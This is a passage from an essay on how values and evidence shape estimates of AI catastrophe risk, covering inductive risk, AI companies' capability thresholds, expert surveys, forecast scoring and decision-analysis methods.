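Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence to demand but are never evidence, so wanting X to be true is no reason to believe it. That limit separates her view from the distortion Kahan describes, in which people believe whatever suits their group. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a pathologist who leans towards "harmless" out of concern for workers' jobs may report the same count as one who wants to please the company.

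### Can careful wording keep values out?

Gregor Betz (2013) answers in *In defence of the value free ideal* that researchers don't have to make most of these choices on the public's behalf. They can give a range for the number of tumours, work out the results with and without assuming a safe dose, and show what happens at several significance levels. They can also make a conclusion conditional on a value judgement, as in "if you accept this rate of false alarms, the chemical counts as harmful", and leave that judgement to whoever uses the result.

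Betz takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, as a model. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six levels of knowledge and recommends a kind of statement for each. Authors who know enough give a full probability distribution. Those who know less may give a range, or only say whether something will rise or fall, and those who know very little say so.

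In a later book, which Betz quotes, Douglas replies that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is again a moral judgement. This is Rudner's second argument in a new form. Betz responds that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claims that coal burns and that plutonium is toxic. People could in theory be wrong about those too, but no practical decision depends on that possibility.

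Betz is right that such claims exist, but on AI they are not very useful. "Nobody can rule out that AI will cause human extinction by 2100" is about as safe as a claim can be, and both the sceptics and the concerned participants could accept it. But a government couldn't use it to decide whether to worry more about AI than about the many other things nobody can rule out. To learn more, it needs estimates that may well be wrong. As Rudner said, how much error to risk for a more useful answer depends on what is at stake.

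Researchers also can't list every choice they make. Pathologists can report borderline growths separately, but someone still has to decide which growths are borderline. Betz treats such gaps as practical limits on an ideal that scientists should approach as closely as they can. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, similarly defines the ideal as avoiding significant value judgements "as much as possible". Douglas's examples don't refute this modest form of the ideal.

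Inductive risk probably explains little of the experts' disagreement about extinction. Rounding 7% up to 10% raises the estimate by a factor of less than 1.5, whereas the two groups' medians in the 2023 study differ by a factor of about 170. Values could have a larger effect if they influence which reference class an expert adopts. An expert might prefer the comparison with the extinct mammals because wrongly dismissing it would be much worse than wrongly believing it. But that is a reason to take precautions, and using it to raise the risk estimate as well would be the double counting described above.

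### Where AI companies draw the line

AI companies often need more than a probability, because they have to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

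In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold that month. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Each verdict is a yes or a no, so Anthropic had to decide how sure it needed to be before giving it.

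At the lower threshold, Anthropic seems to take doubt as a reason for caution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having the lower-threshold capabilities. The word fits, because a company can reasonably treat a model as dangerous without believing that it probably is.

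Doubt seems to count the other way at the higher threshold, where Anthropic was uncertain about Mythos 5.1 but still placed it below that threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that final thresholds encourage this, because any missing evidence becomes a reason to say "not crossed". It proposes earlier warning levels, with triggers that companies set before they see the results. Partial evidence would then be a reason to escalate, and a company would have to justify not escalating.

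Anthropic could defend the difference by saying that a false alarm does more harm at the higher threshold, where safeguards would presumably be stricter. But a new weapon could also do far more harm than a known one. Suppose that at the lower threshold a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so the company should act above 10%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad at the higher threshold as at the lower one, and a miss is a hundred times as bad, the company should act there above about 1.1%. Anthropic may believe the probability was lower than that, but readers can't tell from a verdict of "not crossed" whether the company found a low probability or has a high tolerance for misses.

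Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new AI models, agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in ability before it arrived. This is a factual doubt, and how much it matters depends on the threshold, the highest risk someone will accept. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to 1.1%. If it catches only half, a pass lowers it to 5.3%. Both figures are below a threshold of 10% and above a threshold of 1%, so someone with either threshold would make the same decision whichever test was used.

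A company can also change a verdict by changing the definition. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's higher threshold used to cover help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet it, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, since a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them. If so, a model that met the old threshold could fall below the new one without becoming any less dangerous.

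The same trade-off arises each time a user asks an AI a question. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Two months later, Anthropic cut the blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If Anthropic built a more accurate filter, it may have reduced false alarms without missing more dangerous requests, just as a toxicologist can by testing more rats. If it only relaxed the old filter, it made a value judgement that having fewer false alarms was worth missing more dangerous requests.

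### What counts as a catastrophe?

Values also help determine which harms a risk estimate covers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no further safeguards.

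This figure sounds far more alarming than most figures for extinction, but catastrophe is defined much more broadly than extinction. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and "civilization-scale intangible harms" such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

| What counts | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or vast intangible harm (MIT) | 2030 | 10% or more for each of 18 risks |
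| Extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low life satisfaction (2023 forecasting study) | 2100 | Sceptics 7.6%, concerned 35% |
| Extinction or a collapse without recovery (2023 forecasting study) | 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |

These studies had different respondents, so the differences between the first row and the others can't all be due to the definitions. But the last two rows come from the same respondents, and the sceptics' median is about 60 times higher under the broader definition.

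A sum of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, and Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian each did more damage. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses for the United States, it is worth as much as 10,000 lives, a hundredth of the million deaths that also count as a catastrophe. Although MIT doesn't claim that the two are equally bad, it puts them in one category, so a reader can't tell from the 10% whether the experts expected mass death or an expensive computer failure.

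MIT adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. The probability and that verdict have to use the same definition of catastrophe. The verdict is easy to accept if catastrophe means a million deaths, but less so if it means $100 billion in damage. By that definition the risk from American hurricanes would also be intolerable, yet people continue to live in Florida.

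The 10% is also an average across the experts. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%, although most of them think the risk is small. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added together. An engineered plague, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Even so, broad definitions are useful, because a government has reasons to prevent disasters that leave most people alive. Even with what MIT calls pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the experts put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment. An estimate that counted only extinction would mostly leave out those two.

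Once researchers have fixed a definition, the probability that something will meet it is a factual matter. Values enter through the choice of definition, much as they enter a scientist's choice of what to study.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Some definitions are harder to fix because they use words that both describe and evaluate. Calling a person cruel, for example, both describes and condemns their behaviour. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such ideas *thick concepts*. As Betz explains, Hilary Putnam argued in 2002 that they tie facts and values together so closely that science can't get rid of value judgements. Betz says that his own defence of value-free reporting doesn't answer this objection, since hedging a claim doesn't change the words in it.

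The usual reply is that we can split a thick word into a description and an evaluation. "This car is safe" becomes "this car has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles" and "that is few enough". People can then check the crash rate and argue about whether it is low enough. "AI threatens office jobs" splits similarly into a forecast that AI will do the work and a judgement that this would be bad for someone.

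"Misuse" is harder to define without a value judgement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against "misuse", while organisations pursuing "beneficial applications" in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could ask the same question about a virus, so a description of misuse has to mention the user's purpose. "Using the model to kill people with a disease" describes one clear case. But if an army wanted to use the model to break into an enemy's power grid, people who agreed on every detail of the plan could still disagree about whether it was misuse, depending on what they thought of the war.

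Putnam denied that the descriptive half can be separated from the evaluative half. Surgeons caused great pain before there were anaesthetics but were not usually cruel, so "cruel" must mean more than "causing great pain". To know which painful acts are cruel, one has to understand why people condemn cruelty. The same seems true of misuse, since a list of forbidden requests written without any idea of what makes them wrong would soon misclassify new cases.

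This shows that people need values to write the description, but not that they need them to apply it afterwards. If forecasters agree to count only attacks that use an AI-designed pathogen and kill more than a thousand people, a pacifist and a general can use the same count.

Evidence and values are harder to separate when the risk is the collapse of democratic norms. A researcher could count cancelled elections and jailed journalists, but someone who thinks democracy mainly means economic equality would count different things. Two experts could agree about everything that happened between now and 2030 and still disagree about whether democratic norms had collapsed.

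## How can claims about the probability of AI catastrophe be tested?

A credence is subjective because it belongs to a particular person, but we can still use events to judge whose credences are better, as long as everyone can recognise the event. If two experts can't agree on whether democratic norms have collapsed, nobody can find out which of them predicted it better. Testing credences against events works well for forecasts about the next few years of AI but hardly at all for extinction.

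### From a fear to a forecast

"AI will get out of hand" is compatible with almost any future. To turn this fear into a forecast, someone has to describe an event, set a date and choose a judge. The judge matters because no description covers every case. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 2025). Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. For its newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute made the panel the judge of whether AGI exists.

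Hopes about AI must also be turned into specific forecasts before they can be tested. One testable version of "AI will transform medicine" is the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that drugs discovered by AI will bring in 25% of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040. This forecast captures only part of the hope, since drug sales are a poor measure of whether people live longer.

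AI can quickly approach the level that experts forecast for it. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts:

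score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for forecasts of 20% and 0.1%, which are close to the medians of the concerned participants and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
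|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

The rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 20% and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the same person says 0.1%, the expected score rises to about 0.20.

A single outcome can't settle which of two forecasters was right. If one gives an event a 0.1% chance, the other gives it 20%, and it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.999 / 0.8, or about 1.25. An observer who started out trusting both equally should then be only 56% confident in the lower estimate. Forecasts of many events are a much better test. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about twenty should happen, and if none does, the estimates were almost certainly too high.

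Nobody could record human extinction, so people can only ever score forecasts of it if humanity survives. The lowest probability then always gets the best score, so a forecaster who cared only about the score should say 0%, whatever they believed.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so researchers can score them without waiting until 2100. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that the method worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for extinction, where more effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth. Forecasters who all make the same mistake can also get perfect scores, because they predict one another correctly.

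### The 2022 tournament and its first results

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, along with many shorter-term events. They could earn money by persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives median forecasts for human extinction by 2100 from any cause of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor report medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

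Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they can't soon be proved wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If this explanation is right, some of the disagreement comes from biased reasoning. But the same pattern would appear if those participants sincerely believed that dangerous AI was decades away. Some participants blamed the lack of persuasion on the format, in which they exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for an answer.

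By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them were about progress in AI, and both groups had expected much less progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
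| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong about AI, but this doesn't show that they were better forecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

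Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that trends would continue.

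### Should a good record raise trust in a p(doom)?

The institute hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate quarter.

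Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, so a real link could have gone undetected. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because predicting a benchmark score and predicting whether people will keep control of a superintelligence may require different knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) shows that the best models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on questions that can be scored, but for the same reason, this does not make a model's p(doom) trustworthy.

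Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that we have less reason to trust someone's claim that AI is all hype if that person has a record of being surprised by progress in AI. This argument applies only to sceptics whose low p(doom) depends on slow progress. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and previously worked for the institute.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of having the better score. Their forecasts differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true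 probability is below 1%, and then only slightly, so the better forecaster's average advantage is about 0.0000003 points per question. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.2.

The trillion is so large mostly because the two forecasters get different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. Testers would need even fewer if they asked only about rare events. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none happens, that is evidence of exaggeration, because accurate estimates would produce this result only about 5% of the time. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they call this kind of error "empirically undetectable". They have better reason to doubt that forecasting skill carries over, since someone could be excellent at judging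 rare floods and bank failures and still be wrong about AI.

### How the question changes the answer

Researchers have to find out what someone's credence is before they can score it, and the wording of the question can change the answer enormously. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute, replying to readers of its announcement, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader answered that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter. We don't know how much the percentage format affects experts' p(doom) estimates, and won't until someone asks them both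 ways.

The best-known survey of AI researchers has a similar problem. AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and half said 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers criticise the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, partly because some questions required people to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to answer.

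Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That seems fair, and a survey can't find this out without mentioning extinction. But Dietterich also doubted that many respondents had carefully analysed the risk, and nobody asked them to explain their numbers. A median of 5% may therefore be evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger, but little evidence of its size.

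Researchers can also misreport the question they asked. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its panel and asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who was certain progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 25% while giving rapid progress no chance. The institute corrected its account, which now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

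*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in June and July 2024. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. The researchers answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
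| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3.4% to argue that extinction gets too much attention. The figure is good evidence of what researchers think of first, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and a flood of false news at 99% can reasonably name false news as the greater worry. Which danger researchers name depends on how likely they think each one is, how bad it would be and how soon it would come. Their answers therefore reflect values as well as probability estimates, whereas AI Impacts tried to measure only the estimates.

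Sorting the answers into categories also required judgement. Karanam, who did most of it, acknowledges this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and says that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. For example, one researcher wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team filed this under general safety. Even so, existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together make up at most 8.4% of the answers. More serious weaknesses are that only 7.6% of the researchers invited took part and that they answered in 2024, when AI was far less capable. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people both questions, with half answering the open one first.

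### Are the numbers too unreliable for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on anyone's p(doom). They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, theory and personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, but no past cases are similar enough to AI extinction. Theory can help when an event has no precedent. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can use physics and records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often a large one will come. Nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

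Their argument is partly about legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better reason than a controversial guess. If officials banned companies from publishing their AI models for anyone to download, the companies and their users would certainly be worse off. They could fairly ask why the officials had relied on a forecaster who said 10% rather than one who said 0.1%.

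They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting and some scoring rules penalize low estimates severely. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so it seems safer to report the top of one's range. But nobody could impose that penalty after an extinction. A figure near the top of a range can also be correct. For example, someone who thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right should report the average, about 0.5%.

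Hickman replies that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vague forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. The decision rule for false alarms and misses supports this reply. If a government thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm and still takes no precautions, it is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 1%.

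Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that "below 1%" is a much weaker claim than "0.38%", and that many policies can be justified without even the weaker claim. They favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Better security at AI companies might be one, since it also protects them from ordinary theft. But without some view of how likely disaster is, it is hard to justify either a ban on training larger models or a decision to let companies carry on as they are.

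Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge cyberattack that uses AI at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the person had said only that the risk was "tiny" and that a cyberattack would make them "more concerned".

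Hickman's other evidence is a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasters can predict wars, but weaker evidence that they can predict extinction by 2100, because the forecasters on Ukraine had fresh evidence every week and an answer within three months.

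### Two numbers instead of one

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking experts for belief and plausibility, not only a probability. *Belief* measures how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die with one star, two blank faces and three unseen faces, belief in a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

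Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: the share of the evidence for an outcome, the share against it and the share that is unknown. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first by the sum of the first two, which ignores the unknown part. Two experts with the same p(doom) can then be in very different positions:

| | For | Against | Unknown | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
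|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert who claims full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who admits near-total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

If both experts told a minister only "25%", the minister would not learn that one has weighed a great deal of evidence while the other has almost none. Lohn also shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much is unknown. Lohn advises still asking experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

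Those questions are useful, but the 25% in the last row depends heavily on the assumption in Lohn's formula that the unknown part resembles the known part. Someone who instead gives each unseen face of the die an even chance of having a star would put the probability of rolling a star at 5/12, or 42%, rather than 33%. The same assumption would put the ignorant expert's p(doom) at about 50%. That expert has so little evidence that the probability depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the unknown part.

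Experts' estimates are also difficult to combine. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and another assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying their figures gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe, 68% for agreement on safety and 29% for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to total 100%, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. A third method, logarithmic pooling, works roughly like an average and suits experts who have studied the same evidence.

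| Method | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did, which makes sense if each expert has independent evidence of safety. AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so pooling their estimates seems better. If the experts meant that the remaining 85% and 80% were unknown rather than evidence of safety, Dempster's and Yager's rules would both give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that no method is always right and that some cases produce paradoxes.

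Belief and plausibility are also harder to test than a probability. An expert who reports a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% has allowed for almost any outcome, so it is hard to see what event would count against that estimate. Lohn answers that the change is meant mainly to help people understand and communicate risk, rather than to improve accuracy.

Lohn gives no rule for how a government should act on the two numbers. If it should take precautions when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, a belief of 0.1% counts against acting and a plausibility of 99.7% counts in favour. A government that always went by belief would ignore every new danger until evidence accumulated, which for extinction could be too late, while one that always went by plausibility would have to prepare even for an alien invasion. How much weight to give each number depends on how much people are willing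 to give up for protection against dangers they don't understand, and they can disagree about that even when they agree on all three of the expert's numbers.

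## How can the values behind a verdict on AI be brought into the open?

A minister who knows how likely a catastrophe is must still decide how much to give up to avoid it. That decision is subjective in that it depends on values, which people often leave unstated. Someone who says "the risk from AI is too high" may think disaster is likely, or may think it unlikely but refuse to take even a small chance. Several methods can show which they mean.

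### Asking for probabilities and values separately

Decision analysis is a way of making a choice by stating each part of it separately. Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model that would help vaccine researchers but might also help terrorists. An analyst first lists the options, such as releasing the model with or without filters, and the possible outcomes of each. The analyst then asks experts on viruses and security how likely each outcome is, but not what the company should do. A wider group judges how good or bad the outcomes would be, because a virologist has no special authority on how many faster vaccines would make up for a higher chance of an attack. Finally, the analyst combines these probabilities and values into an expected utility for each option.

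Finally, the analyst changes one input at a time to see what reverses the verdict. If the verdict is the same at every probability between 1% and 20%, the experts don't need to agree on where in that range the probability lies. The analyst can vary values in the same way. In Jones's model, with the facts held fixed, raising γ from 1 to 3 cut the acceptable risk from 33% to 2%.

The procedure relies on honest answers. Someone who wants a particular verdict can pick a probability that produces it. This is harder when different people supply the probabilities and the values, since neither group alone controls the result.

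### Exchanging inputs

Two people who disagree about going ahead with AI can find out why by borrowing each other's numbers. Let p be the probability that going ahead causes a catastrophe. Let B, the benefit, be how much better things would be with AI than without it if all goes well, and let L, the loss, be how much worse a catastrophe would be than all going well. Going ahead has the higher expected utility when

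p × L/B < 1

The table shows four disputes between a worried person, who wants to stop, and a hopeful person, who wants to go ahead. Each calculation multiplies a probability by a ratio of loss to benefit.

| | Worried person | Hopeful person | Worried person with the other's ratio | Hopeful person with the other's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute 1 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 20% × 100 = 20, stop | 0.1% × 10 = 0.01, go |
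| Dispute 2 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | 2% × 10 = 0.2, go | 2% × 100 = 2, stop |
| Dispute 3 | 5% × 50 = 2.5 | 1% × 10 = 0.1 | 5% × 10 = 0.5, go | 1% × 50 = 0.5, go |
| Dispute 4 | 20% × 50 = 10 | 4% × 10 = 0.4 | 20% × 10 = 2, stop | 4% × 50 = 2, stop |

In dispute 1, both people keep their verdicts after swapping ratios, so their disagreement comes from probability. The hopeful person already thinks a catastrophe would be worse, relative to the benefits, than the worried person does, so arguing about how terrible extinction would be won't settle the dispute. In dispute 2, they agree on the probability and each changes sides after taking the other's ratio, so their disagreement comes from values.

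Both inputs matter in disputes 3 and 4, so it helps to work out each person's break-even probability, which is 1 divided by the ratio. In both disputes, the worried person would stop if the probability were above 2%, and the hopeful person would stop if it were above 10%. Both would go ahead if the true figure were below 2% and stop if it were above 10%, so their values divide them only between those figures. They should first look for evidence that could move the probability out of that range. If there is none, they can argue about values or look for another option that both could accept, such as a delay.

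In the 2023 forecasting study, the concerned participants' median p(doom) was so much higher than the sceptics' that the two groups could have disagreed only about the probability, even if their values were very different.

The ratio reflects expectations as well as values, though, because B depends partly on what people expect AI to achieve. Two people should tell each other what benefits they expect before they conclude that their values differ. The exchange also doesn't work with someone who objects that nobody asked the world's permission, because that objection doesn't depend on either number.

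### Scoring several values at once

A single ratio is too crude for many decisions about AI, which may affect safety, research, privacy and cost. Multi-criteria decision analysis gives each option a score on each criterion, usually from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, then weights the criteria and adds up the results. The British government's guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates this with four invented policies for manufacturing:

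| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total with first weights | Total with second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | **85** | 82.5 |
| Option B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Option C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | **83** |
| Option D | 60 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 32.5 | 27 |
| First weights | 25% | 50% | 10% | 15% | | |
| Second weights | 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% | | |

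A modest change in the weights puts C ahead of A, so people choosing between those two need to discuss their values. They can reject B without that discussion, because it comes last either way. Scores can matter as much as weights. An earlier table in the guide gives C only 40 on the first criterion, and with that score A would win under both sets of weights.

The guide warns against setting weights by asking how important each criterion is in general. A family buying a car may care most about safety, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety shouldn't affect their choice much. The guide therefore recommends *swing weighting*, in which people judge how much the gap between the best and worst options on one criterion matters compared with the gap on another. This would improve many arguments about AI, because saying that safety comes first doesn't settle how much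 a particular difference in safety matters. If two filters for an AI model would stop nearly the same number of attacks but one would block far more medical research, even someone who puts safety first might choose the filter that blocks less research.

Adding up scores assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for the lack of another. Some people deny this, perhaps because they think no amount of cheap medicine could justify exposing people to a risk they have refused. Any weight they gave to consent would then misrepresent their view. British officials already drop options that fail a minimum standard before they score the rest, and analysts can treat consent as such a standard. But if another person's minimum is that dying patients get new treatments as soon as possible, there may be no option left, and analysts can use the method to reveal that conflict but not to resolve it.

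### Asking the public what it would accept

Workshops suit small groups. To learn the values of a whole population, researchers use stated-preference surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something or which of two packages they would choose. A survey could describe a set of benefits from AI and ask what chance of catastrophe people would accept to get them. Someone who accepts 0.1% but refuses 1% treats the catastrophe as between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as the benefits are good. This is easier than asking people how many times larger the harm from extinction would be than the benefit from a cure for cancer.

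Answers to such questions can stay almost the same even when the quantities in them change greatly. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people likewise treat probabilities of 0.1% and 1% as alike, the calculated ratio means very little. Researchers should therefore give different people different probabilities and check that the answers change.

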